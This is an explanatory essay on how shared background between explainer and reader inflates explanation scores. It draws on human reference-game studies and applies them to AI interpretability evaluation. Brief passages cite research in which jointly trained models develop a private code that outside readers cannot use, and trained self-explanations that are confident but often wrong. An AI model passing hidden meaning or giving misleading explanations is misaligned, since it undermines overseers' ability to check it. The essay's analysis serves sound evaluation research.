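# When a shared background between explainer and reader makes explanations look better than they are

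## What can make an explanation score well besides being clear?

An explanation is text or speech that helps somebody do something, such as repair a machine, pick out an object or predict what a computer program will do next. The obvious way to judge one is to give it to a reader and see how well they do the task. One technician might leave another a note at the end of a shift that reads, "Tuesday thing again, did a Marek, watch the left one." If the two have looked after the same pumps for six years, the other will know at once which fault has come back, which repair it got and which valve to check. A new hire who finds the same note on her second day can't use it. She may well be the best technician of the three, but she lacks the shared experience that the note relies on.

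Hospital staff can find the same notes clear or confusing depending on their background. Talha, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Communication Gaps to Enhance Patient Safety*, describe abbreviations that save staff time but change meaning between specialties, which confuses rotating staff and colleagues elsewhere. According to *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit*, handover notes in medical jargon are a major obstacle, especially for new and agency staff. *No BLT*, a review of acronyms in medical records, cites a study in which Sherriff and colleagues gave doctors from different specialties the same acronyms, taken from the notes of five departments. Oncologists scored 71.6% and paediatricians 55.4%, so a test of how clear the acronyms are will give different results depending on which doctors take it.

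How good an explanation is depends on the reader, so a score obtained with one reader may not hold for another. The explainer is whoever writes the explanation, and the reader is whoever uses it. The explainer's usual reader is the insider, and an outsider is a reader who lacks some of the background that the explainer and insider share.

The point has become pressing in AI research, where models now write explanations of other models and the readers are often models too. In 2023 OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in an older model, GPT-2, and then score the results. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which it said meant that "according to GPT‑4" the explanations accounted for most of what made the neuron respond strongly.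 Without the phrase "according to GPT‑4", the score could be mistaken for a property of the text alone, when it also depends on GPT-4 as the reader.

### What an explainer and a reader can share

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the speaker meant. "We don't expect our utterances to be understandable by just anyone", they wrote. Speakers build on common ground, which is what two parties know and know that they both know. Some of it comes from their shared experiences and earlier conversations, and some comes from belonging to the same community, which brings knowledge of a subject.

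One of Clark's experiments shows how both general knowledge and a brief shared history can help people understand a phrase. People read that a photographer had asked a man "to do a Napoleon for the camera", and most of them took it to mean tucking a hand inside the coat. Nobody had taught them the phrase, but they knew about Napoleon and could assume that the writer knew they did. Other people read "I have always wanted to do a Nancy King to the salad". Nancy King is a made-up name, so they couldn't understand the sentence unless the experimenter had first told them a story about her that left only one sensible reading. A few minutes of this shared history were enough for them to accept the sentence and read it as predicted.

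Outsiders can learn a subject by studying it, but they can't learn a pair's shared history that way. A large community usually has the subject knowledge already, so an oncologist's abbreviations will work for oncologists she has never met. No textbook covers a phrase like "did a Marek", which comes from a pair's history, so a reader can know everything about pumps and still be lost. Psychologists have watched pairs build up such wording in reference games, experiments in which a describer uses only words to get a matcher to pick out the right picture.

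With AI models there is a third kind of shared background, which comes from how developers made them. Describing it takes a few terms. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, computes on those, and turns the result back into words. An activation is the numbers at one point in that computation. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to some pattern in the input, such as text about sailing. The activation of a single neuron or feature is how strongly it responds. One common tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation down into a weighted combination of vectors from a learned dictionary, and the vectors get their labels only afterwards, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. When researchers score an explanation, a model called a simulator reads it and predicts what the target model,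 or some part of it, will do. The target model is the one the explanation is about.

An explainer model and a reader model can share training data or initial weights (the adjustable numbers a model has before training), or developers can train the two together so that each adapts to the other. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an example of such joint training. One copy of Claude turns an activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This measures how well the explanation works for the second copy, a reader trained together with the explainer.

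Shared training data is harder to see, since it can link models whose makers have no connection to each other. It probably shows up as shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at models that grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it made some of the same errors and marked them as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own provider or family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used other models and datasets, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two findings differ on how much the provider matters. Overlapping training text is a plausible cause of both, though a correlation between finished models cannot separate it from other causes. Whatever the cause, choosing a simulator from another company does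 not ensure that it is independent of the explainer.

The best-controlled comparison of these ties comes from outside the study of explanations, in work on subliminal learning. There, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for elephants, generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers picks up the fondness, although the numbers do not mention elephants. Earlier work had suggested that this might need shared initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the ties one at a time and counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. In the Pythia family of models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, 47% when they shared initial weights but had seen the training data in a different order, 16% when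 they shared the order but not the weights, and 19% when they shared neither. Among the runs that met this criterion, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 for pairs with neither tie. In a second family, OLMo, transfer was more frequent with a shared body of training text (48%) than with shared initial weights (37%).

So no single tie is necessary, and much more gets across when the two are the same model than when they share any one tie. This may not apply to explanations, because Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's output, whereas a simulator usually just reads. But the experiment shows that text can carry something from one model to another that no person would find in it, and that how much gets across depends on what the two models have in common.

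### Gain and insider advantage

To compare readers takes a little notation. Let S(e, r) be the score of reader r with explanation e, and S(none, r) the score of the same reader on the same questions without it, the no-explanation baseline. Then

gain(e, r) = S(e, r) − S(none, r)

insider advantage(e) = gain(e, insider) − gain(e, outsider)

Suppose a target model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two readers each try to predict which option it picks, once without the explanation and once with it.

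| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Outsider | 45 | 60 | 15 |

The insider's score rose from 50 to 90 after reading the explanation, and the outsider's rose from 45 to 60, so the insider advantage is 40 − 15 = 25 points. The 90 alone makes the explanation look much better than it is, because 50 of those points came from lucky guesses (worth about 25 with four options) and prior knowledge of how such models behave. The outsider also gained 15 points, so that much of the insider's gain plausibly comes from the ordinary meaning of the words. Only the insider gained the other 25, and one possible source is private convention, wording that the pair has settled on and others do not share. The final scores differ by 30 points rather than 25 because the insider started 5 points ahead.

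The baseline score, measured without an explanation, is often high. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave simulators a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanation and no examples of the target model's behaviour. Scores still passed 0.7 on several datasets. If only the score with the explanation were reported, readers would attribute this baseline performance to the explanation.

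*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction, under the name simulatability gain, but notes that a reader who starts at 90 cannot gain more than 10 points. The paper therefore also divides the gain by the room left above the baseline. In the invented example, the insider gained 40 of 50 available points (80%) and the outsider 15 of 55 (27%), so both measures favor the insider. The two measures can disagree, however. If the insider had started at 85 and finished at 95, the gain would be 10 and the insider advantage would be minus 5, but the insider would have closed two thirds of the remaining gap, compared with the outsider's 27%. Because the plain difference can hide an advantage when baselines are far apart, it is worth calculating both.

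A worse problem is that readers also differ in ability, which affects how much they gain from an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger model and asked each to predict the explainer's answers to follow-up questions. The weaker model gained about 30 points on average and the stronger about 15. Hong and Roth attributed the difference to the stronger model having less room to improve, since it predicted fairly well to begin with. Their 28 human participants, who saw only a subset of the items, went from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the weaker model were labeled the "insider" and the stronger one the "outsider", the results would show an insider advantage of about 15 points, with no private convention needed to explain it.

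Whether an explanation counts as useful or harmful can depend on which simulator is used to test it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their own odd behaviour and tested the explanations on five simulators of very different strength. The explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. They were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong simulators did better with the transcript alone.

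An insider advantage is therefore evidence of shared background only if the outsider is otherwise similar to the insider, especially in skill at the task. In the invented example, the outsider being a poorer reader could account for some or all of the 25 points. Comparing the insider with an outsider who knows the subject but not the pair's history isolates the effect of that history. If the outsider knows neither, the comparison can't separate the effect of the history from that of subject knowledge.

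The closest published measure to this one is the "evaluator gap" in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026). It is the score an explanation gets from the reader trained alongside its explainer, minus the score it gets from a reader trained independently. Dingeto doesn't subtract a separate baseline for each reader but sets zero at chance level, which partly serves the same purpose. He also checked whether the independent reader was just worse. If it were, it should have failed to use the true statements as well as the false wording that only the trained pair could use (a private code), but it could still use the true statements.

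An insider advantage is not in itself a fault. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, held that people in conversation aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and the technician's note met that standard. Spelling everything out for a stranger would have taken the writer ten minutes, and the colleague would have learned nothing new. If only those two will ever read the note, 90 is the right score to quote and the new hire's score is irrelevant.

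Relying on shared background becomes a fault when the intended reader lacks it. Hospital discharge letters go to general practitioners, and *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* reports that researchers in Sydney asked local practitioners what the six most common abbreviations in one hospital's letters meant in context. Up to 47% got them wrong, though the abbreviations presumably worked well enough for the hospital's own staff. The same mismatch exists when a simulator scores an explanation of an AI model but a person has to act on it.

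## How do two people come to share names that others do not use?

The names two people share are easier to observe as they form than a hospital's abbreviations, which staff have used for years by the time anyone studies them. Two strangers can settle on a set of names in under half an hour, and the conversation can be recorded.

In a reference game that Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer described in 1964, one person talked a partner through a set of abstract drawings, and the same drawings came up repeatedly. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) gives the example of a drawing that one participant first called "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass", and finally "the martini".

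In 1966 Krauss and Weinheimer compared people whose partner could answer them with people who spoke into a tape recorder for a later listener. With a live partner, the average name shrank from ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report that names for the tape recorder did not shorten at all, while Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, say only that they shortened less. Either way, the listener's responses, rather than repetition, explain most of the drop.

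### The tangram game

In the best-known version of the game, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used 12 tangrams, which are black silhouettes made from the same seven geometric pieces that look vaguely like people or objects. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them, each with the same 12 cards. One student, the describer, had the cards in a set order, in two rows of six, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The describer went through the cards in order, and the two could talk freely until the matcher had put her cards in the same order. The experimenters then told them about any mismatches, gave both sets a new order and started the next round. Six rounds took about 25 minutes.

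Eight pairs played. Describers averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The word count dropped most between the first and second rounds. Errors were rare, at 2%.

One describer introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round he called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone to ask the matcher whether this would do. In the third he still mentioned the arms but no longer made it a question. From the fourth round on he called it "the ice skater", and by the sixth he said only those three words. He needed only one turn each time, which makes this example tidier than most of the transcripts. The change from "a person" to "the person" is typical, though, and it works only if the matcher already knows which one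 he means.

Other pairs named the same figure differently, and one describer called it a ballerina. For another figure, one pair never agreed on a name, and the describer ended up talking about "your monk and my machine-gun".

Descriptions became shorter within a round because the matcher had fewer cards left to rule out. The twelfth card was the only one left, so it hardly needed a description. This does not explain why descriptions also became shorter from one round to the next, since every round began with the same number of cards. In the first round, describers used 4.6 fewer words with each position they moved along. In the sixth, the drop was only 0.4 words per position, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the pairs were relying on names they had already agreed on. This comparison is not conclusive, because an eight-word description cannot shrink as much as a 41-word one.

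### Proposing, mending and accepting

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, the describer proposes a name, and the pair can build on it once the matcher has accepted it and both of them know that she has. She can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. If the name won't do, the describer can correct himself or add a detail, and the matcher can ask for more or suggest a different name. Older theories treated the speaker as if he were writing to a distant reader, with nothing more to do once he had found and said the shortest phrase that singled the thing out.

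In one exchange, the describer described a figure at length as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". He said yes, and in the next round he called the figure "the guy pointing to the left". The name the pair kept therefore came from the matcher, and it replaced a description the describer had probably thought was good.

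The pairs rarely had to repair descriptions as the game went on. Matchers accepted the describer's proposal right away for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the sixth. They asked for more description on 36% of the figures at first and 3% at the end.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain all this by a principle they call "least collaborative effort". The describer and the matcher try to keep down the total work they do between the first proposal and the final okay. This explains why people offer names they know to be inadequate, which the older theories cannot explain. Thinking up the perfect phrase takes the describer time, and it may be quicker to say something rough and let the matcher object.

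The same pressure affects which part of a description pairs keep. First-round descriptions often gave a likeness and then some geometry, such as a candle with a diamond at the top and a long column below. Describers combined the two for 42% of the figures. By the sixth round, 77% of their names used only the likeness, which is easier to keep because it covers the whole figure in a word or two. The geometry had helped the matcher see the likeness, and once she saw it, the pair no longer needed the geometry. But the geometry is probably the part that a newcomer could check against the picture.

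Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called such an agreement a conceptual pact, meaning a temporary agreement about how to think of a thing. They tested whether people keep to a pact after they no longer need it. As Clark and Bangerter describe the experiment, some pairs worked with a set of 12 pictures that included three shoes, and others with a set that had only one of the three. The first group had to call the shoe that was in both sets something like "the dress shoe", while the second could say "the shoe". After a few rounds, the first group got a new set in which that shoe was the only one. "The shoe" was now enough, so a speaker who says no more than necessary should have switched to it, but most kept saying "the dress shoe". The more firmly a pair had established the name, the longer they kept it.

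Habit alone would also produce that result. But speakers tended to drop the extra word when they got a new partner, although they had said it just as often. This counts against habit, and the name seems to have been specific to the pair.

### Learning what one partner means

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, put these findings into a mathematical model. A speaker in the model is never sure what words mean to the person opposite. He holds a set of possible dictionaries for this partner, each with a probability, and a more general belief about how meanings vary across the community. After each round he finds out which picture the partner chose, and he updates both by Bayes' rule:

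P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

Here φ is the partner's dictionary, meaning what the words mean to this partner. Θ describes how meanings vary across the community, and D is the record of rounds played with this partner. The first factor measures how well a given dictionary explains what the partner did. The other two measure how plausible that dictionary was to begin with.

A small invented case shows how it works. There are two pictures, A and B, and one word, "skater". To the partner the word means either A or B, and the describer starts out thinking both equally likely. Suppose people choose the picture that the word means to them 90% of the time and slip 10% of the time. The describer says "skater" and the partner picks A. Then

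P(she means A | she picked A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

A second pick of A brings this to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, and a third to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) = 0.9986. If she had picked B the second time, the two picks would have cancelled out and he would be back at 0.50.

Now a stranger takes her place. To guess what "skater" means to the stranger, the describer must estimate what share of people use the word for A. Suppose he starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By a standard result, if he has met n people and s of them mean A, the chance that the next one does is (s + 1) / (n + 2). If he has met only one partner and she certainly means A, the chance that the stranger does too is 2/3. If he is sure of his partner only to degree p, the chance is (1 + p) / 3.

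| Rounds with the partner | Partner means A | Stranger means A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.90 | 0.633 |
| Two successes | 0.988 | 0.663 |
| Three successes | 0.9986 | 0.666 |
| A hundred successes | almost 1 | 0.667 |

The value in the last column will not rise above 0.667, however certain the describer becomes about his partner, because all those rounds concern one person. If he met two more people who also mean A, it would rise to 0.80.

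Even 0.633 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the partner's first pick showed what "skater" meant to her before the game. In a real game she may have guessed, then learned from the feedback that A was right. If so, her later picks would show only that she remembers the feedback. A stranger hasn't had that feedback, so the pair's certainty is no evidence of how a stranger would understand the word, and the describer's estimate for a stranger should stay at 0.50 however many rounds the pair have played. Hawkins and colleagues see the same thing in their simplest simulation, where two players start with two words and no expectations. The first word and the first choice are both random. If the choice happens to be right, the pair build on it, but they would have become just as sure of the opposite meaning if chance had gone the other way.

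People can also come to share names using words that have no ordinary meaning. Hawkins and colleagues gave 127 pairs a list of 16 invented words, such as "niwa", to identify eight shapes. The speaker could send one word per round, and both players then saw whether the listener had chosen the right shape. In the first round, with four shapes on the screen, listeners chose correctly 19% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Most pairs developed a working system over 96 rounds, though 29 pairs were still below 75% correct in the last quarter. Pairs also adapted their words to the task. Those who regularly had to tell very similar shapes apart developed words with narrower meanings than those who did not.

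The model also gives a reason for the long first descriptions. The speaker gives each possible utterance a value:

value = (1 − w) × (average log-probability that the listener chooses the right picture) − w × (number of words)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker minds the effort of talking. The logarithm penalizes leading the listener firmly to the wrong picture far more than leaving her to guess. Suppose he has two words for a picture and is 55% confident in each. Either word alone will mislead her 45% of the time. If he says both, they mislead her only when both are wrong, which is about 20% of the time. Both are right about 30% of the time. In the remaining half they contradict each other, and she is no worse off than before. So at first the second word is worth saying. After a few successes, he is confident enough in either word alone that adding the other is no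 longer worth the effort. In the simulations, the average length fell from about 1.5 words to about 1. This decline resembles the one in the tangram game, though two-word descriptions are much shorter than the 41-word descriptions there.

### What carries over to the next partner

The model predicts that a speaker will go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, but will trust the short names more as one partner after another accepts them. A change of partner would make no difference if people kept one dictionary for everybody, and no community would ever agree on a name if people learned about each partner separately, because they would start over with every new one.

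Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people and put them in groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds of a game with each of the other three in turn, in which they described the same four tangrams to each other. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, as in earlier studies that brought in a newcomer. The first description for each new partner also got shorter from one partner to the next.

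That last result could simply reflect practice at describing tangrams, and Hawkins and colleagues admit that description lengths alone cannot rule this out. The words people chose are better evidence, because people in the same group used more and more of the same words even when they were not playing each other at the time, while different groups settled on different words. Practice would not explain either pattern. Private conventions therefore spread through people who have played with one another, and someone from another group would have to learn them.

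A pair's agreement may also extend to pictures they have never discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested this with 151 pairs. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The pairs then played a reference game with 10 different tangrams. Five appeared in each of the game's five blocks, and the other five appeared only once, as controls. Finally, they described the original 20 again, this time for each other but without feedback. Each tangram in the game had two lookalikes among the 20, so the researchers could test whether a pair who had agreed to call a shape "man" would also describe its lookalikes more similarly than before.

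The partners' descriptions became slightly more similar. Their computed similarity rose by 0.03 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.03) on a scale where 1 means identical. The more alike the pictures looked, the closer each person's new descriptions stayed to the ones from the game, which suggests that people were extending an idea and not just repeating a label.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from the agreed names. People wrote the first set of descriptions alone and the last set for a partner, after a whole game's practice, and either change could make descriptions more alike. The control pictures are meant to account for this. If the agreed names are responsible, the lookalikes of the repeated pictures should show a bigger rise than the lookalikes of the controls. The difference was in the predicted direction, but it was only about 0.01 and its interval reached zero. Ji and colleagues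 call the evidence strong because the Bayes factor was 15.5, and they also report a posterior probability of 0.94. But odds of 15.5 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 0.94, so the two figures are the same fairly modest piece of evidence.

In the game, descriptions shortened more for the repeated pictures than for the control pictures, so tiredness and general practice cannot be the main reason names shrink.

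If a pair's agreement on names does extend to new pictures, it is harder for outsiders to follow the pair's names. A newcomer could learn a list of the names the pair already uses, but the list would not include the name for the next picture, which the two may already partly agree on without having discussed it.

### Is it just memory?

In the accounts so far, speakers keep track of what their partner knows or means. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, think that speakers can do most of this with ordinary memory. They argued against an earlier proposal by Clark and Catherine Marshall that people keep "reference diaries", mental logs of what they have experienced and with whom.

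Horton and Gerrig object that nobody could keep such a diary up to date. Suppose Beth tells four colleagues that she is quitting her job. To make a proper diary entry, each colleague would have to check that each of the others had heard and understood, and then record the result. It is also unclear what one entry would cover. Two guests might attend the same birthday party and be together when one present is opened, but not when the next one is.

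In Horton and Gerrig's view, people simply store what happened: Beth said she was leaving, Alan looked shocked, David laughed. Because Alan and the news are linked in memory, a speaker who later talks to Alan can bring up the news without first working out what he knows. Claire was in the room too but did nothing memorable, so the same speaker may forget that she heard it. Common ground is therefore a by-product of remembering and has the same gaps as memory. Horton and Gerrig allow some exceptions. For example, people who hear a secret probably do make a mental note of who else knows it.

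In the tangram game, this would mean that the describer thinks of "the ice skater" because he is talking to the person he said it to before. A new partner doesn't remind him of it, so the short name comes to mind less readily.

Horton and Gerrig draw on transcripts of 40 phone calls between friends and relatives. Callers mention people by first name without checking that the listener knows who they are, and the listener understands. This shows that speakers rarely check out loud. It is weaker evidence about what they are thinking, because a speaker with a good model of the listener wouldn't need to check out loud either.

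A related theory relies on priming, in which hearing or saying a word makes it come more easily soon afterward. Hawkins and colleagues accept that priming happens in these games but doubt that it can explain the results alone. Priming would lead partners to repeat each other's long descriptions, but it would not explain why the descriptions get shorter. Names also shorten when the matcher is not allowed to speak and the describer learns only whether the choice was right, and they stay long when he learns that she keeps choosing wrongly. Her words cannot have primed him in either case, because she said nothing. A primed word should also stay primed when the speaker gets a new partner, yet speakers go back to longer descriptions.

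These are good arguments against priming, but they are much weaker against Horton and Gerrig's theory. In that theory the partner serves as a cue to memory, so the names people use can already change when the partner changes. Hawkins and colleagues more or less concede this. They suggest that memories tied to particular partners, which slowly blend into expectations about people in general, may be how the brain carries out the inferences their model describes.

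The two still lead to different expectations when the easiest name to recall is one the listener has never heard. A speaker who keeps track of what the listener's words mean should avoid that name, but one who goes by what comes to mind will sometimes say it without noticing.

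## How well can outsiders understand those names?

An outsider who first hears "the ice skater" in the sixth round has missed five rounds of talk about the figure and had no say in what to call it. Michael Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, separated these two disadvantages. They had outsiders, whom they called overhearers, listen to a pair playing the tangram game and try to pick out the same figures. Some overhearers heard every word from the start, while others started listening in the third round, when the pair's descriptions were already much shorter.

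The matchers did best, overhearers who had heard the whole game did worse, and those who joined late did worse still. But Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) note in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* that outsiders in such studies still perform far above chance.

The latecomers made extra errors because they had missed the earlier conversation. It is harder to explain why the overhearers who were there from the start also understood less than the matchers, since they had heard everything the matchers heard. An exchange in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, suggests how this can happen. A describer said that a figure looked like someone trying to climb stairs. The matcher asked whether it had "a diamond on the right side, on a slant", heard that it did, and said "Got it." An overhearer with a different question, such as which foot was higher, would not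 have had it answered. By the sixth round the pair said only "stair climber", and an overhearer who had picked the wrong figure in the first round could easily have kept picking it.

Overhearers may run out of time, because the describer moves on as soon as the matcher is ready. To test this, Schober and Clark let some overhearers stop and start the tape as often as they liked. This didn't seem to help them, according to Catchpole's *Interaction in dialogue* (2006), though she says that operating the cassette player may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra time.

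According to Boyce and colleagues, Murfitt and McAllister (2001) also found that new listeners understood more when they heard descriptions in the original order than in reverse. The words were the same either way, so a short name is probably easier to follow after the long description it came from.

### Partners who had been nearby

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark measured how much work it takes to bring in an outsider who joins the game later and can ask questions. In each of 32 groups of three students, a describer played six rounds with one partner and then six more with another, using the same 12 tangrams. The second partner spent the first six rounds under one of four conditions. Some sat silently beside the describer, where they could see the figures. Some watched and listened by video from the next room. Others sat in the describer's room and heard everything but could not see the figures,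 and the rest did an unrelated task elsewhere.

By the end of the first half, a round took about 50 seconds and the describer used 8 to 11 words per figure. The table shows results from the first round with the second partner. The last column is the number of figures that the describer introduced with a ready-made name, such as "the stair climber" or "stair climber".

| Second partner during the first half | Seconds for the round | Words per figure | Ready-made names |
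|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the describer | 70 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Watching by video | 128 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Hearing but not seeing the figures | 217 | 45.5 | 18% |
| Elsewhere | 196 | 30.4 | 10% |

People who had heard six rounds of names without seeing the pictures were no better off than complete newcomers, and describers used more words with them. They had heard "stair climber" several times but couldn't connect it to a picture.

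Partners who sat beside the describer and partners who watched on video had seen and heard the same things, yet the round took nearly twice as long with the video partners. The extra time may reflect the describers' caution rather than another benefit of taking part. Describers knew where their new partner had been and decided how much to say, so they may have been careful with someone who might not have been paying attention to a screen next door, even if that person had followed well. The numbers measure the pair's effort, and errors stayed at about 2% whatever the second partner's background.

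The extra effort did not last. By their sixth round together, all four kinds of pair took between 38 and 49 seconds. Partners who started out knowing nothing reached that speed after about nine minutes of play. An outsider who can ask questions can therefore learn a private convention in a few minutes. Someone reading a written explanation usually can't ask, so she is more like Schober and Clark's overhearers.

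### Strangers with a single description

Catchpole gave outsiders even less information. Her 72 listeners each heard 12 recorded descriptions, one per figure, and chose from 20 tangrams on a screen, so guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The descriptions came from a mixture of recordings, so nobody could follow one describer through a game. A third of the listeners heard the describer's first attempt at each figure and chose correctly 54% of the time. Another third heard the second attempt and chose correctly 51% of the time, and the final third heard the eighth and chose correctly 42% of the time.

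Some of the recordings came from pairs who could talk freely, and others from describers whose partner was not allowed to answer. For eighth descriptions, listeners were right 47% of the time when the describer's partner could talk and 32% when the partner could not, even though the first kind averaged 6.6 words and the second 17.8. Catchpole had expected the pairs' later names to be harder for outsiders, since two people had tailored them to each other.

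Catchpole's explanation is that a partner who can object weeds out names that only the describer would recognise. In one of her recordings, the describer offered "a duck", the partner thought it looked more like a chicken, and by the eighth time the describer said "Chicken". When she cut the partner's voice out of the recordings, listeners' accuracy on eighth descriptions barely changed (46%), so the advantage must lie in what the describer had learned to say. But the two conditions had different describers, and only 12 recordings were usable, so a few gifted describers could account for some of the difference.

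If Catchpole is right, developing names together can make them clearer to outsiders as well as more private. The effect probably depends a lot on the partner. In her study, the partner saw roughly the same likenesses in the figures as the listeners did, so a name that worked for the partner was likely to work for the listeners too. A partner who saw different likenesses would filter out different names.

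Boyce and colleagues ran the largest test. They used online games in which groups of two to six people had typed descriptions of the same 12 tangrams over six rounds. New readers saw the messages from one turn at a time and chose which of the 12 pictures was being described. In the first experiment, 60 readers read transcripts from 40 games and chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The original players did better, but the names were only partly private, since strangers could often match them to the right pictures.

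Last-round descriptions were slightly harder to understand than first-round ones. Boyce and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A reader who is right 62% of the time has odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.63. The odds ratio for the last round was 0.77, which would take that reader from 62% to about 56%. Its 95% interval ran from 0.53 to 1.10, which includes 1, or no change. A second experiment, with transcripts from 163 games, found a ratio of 0.64 (0.47 to 0.85), which would take the same reader to 51%. Catchpole's fall from 54% to 42% is an odds ratio of 0.62. The two studies, one of speech and one of typed chat, found about the same loss nearly 20 years apart.

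The loss varied with the kind of game. In the first experiment, six-player games showed little or none. In the second, the loss was smaller when matchers could reply only with four emoji than when they could type. This makes sense if names drift furthest when only a few people have to accept them and can negotiate easily.

The choice of picture mattered more than the round. A reader who was right 62% of the time on an average figure would be right about 81% of the time on a figure one standard deviation easier, and about 38% of the time on a figure one standard deviation harder. Some tangrams look so much like something that readers can identify them from almost any description.

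Descriptions that resembled what other players said were also much easier for strangers to understand. Boyce and colleagues measured this resemblance with a language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The odds ratios were 12.5 and 14.8 in the two experiments, and the effect was stronger still in the last round. Those ratios appear to be for a full unit of similarity, from unrelated wording to identical wording. A more realistic difference of 0.2 would multiply the odds by about 1.7, enough to take a reader from 50% to 63%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result was much the same in both experiments. It also explains how pairs can settle on different names that strangers still understand. "Ice skater" and "ballerina", for example, are both sensible things to see in the same figure.

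The 62% slightly overstates how well an outsider understands the names. Readers learned after every choice whether they were right, and they saw each of the 12 pictures about five times in 60 turns. By the end they had some practice with the pictures and with how people tend to describe them, although not with any one pair.

In their third experiment, Boyce and colleagues again compared hearing the history with taking part in it. They hand-picked ten games in which the players had been accurate, the descriptions had shortened a lot and the names were unusual. Each of 196 readers then went through all 72 descriptions from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. After adjusting for practice, they found that reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24, and having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35. On these estimates, a reader who would get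 half of the shuffled descriptions right would get about 69% right if she read them in order, and about 91% if she had played.

By that estimate, taking part helps more than knowing the order of events, which fits Schober and Clark's finding that overhearers who hear the whole game still lag behind the players. But the estimate of how much taking part helps is probably too high. The researchers chose these games partly because the original players had scored well, which alone would widen the gap between players and readers. They also warn that the two groups may not have tried equally hard.

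### A model as the outsider

Recruiting strangers is slow, so a model that could replace them would be useful. Boyce and colleagues tried CLIP, a model trained to match images with their English captions. Given a description and the 12 tangrams, CLIP scores how well each picture fits the text. The highest-scoring picture was the right one 31% of the time. CLIP tended to score some tangrams higher regardless of the text, perhaps because black silhouettes were unlike its training images.

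To correct for this, the researchers trained a readout, a small second model that turns CLIP's 12 scores into a probability for each picture. They trained it on 90% of the descriptions, with the right answers supplied, and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this until they had tested every description. The best readout they tried reached 55%.

People's average of 62% is not far above the model's, but the model only weakly predicted how well people did on individual descriptions. Boyce and colleagues chose 217 descriptions and showed each to about 18 people. The correlation between the model's probability for the right picture and the share of people who chose it was 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45), so the model accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how well people did.

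Some of the mismatch is noise. With 18 readers, the human figure for a description can easily be off by 11 percentage points. But the model also had an advantage that no outsider has, because for this comparison the researchers used a readout trained on the whole collection, including these descriptions and their answers.

An invented case shows how two readers can have the same average and still disagree about what is clear. Four descriptions have the following chances of leading people and a model to the right picture:

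| Description | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Ice skater with both arms out in front" | 90% | 80% |
| "Person kneeling" | 70% | 80% |
| A long account of the triangles and where they join | 60% | 20% |
| "The monk again" | 20% | 60% |

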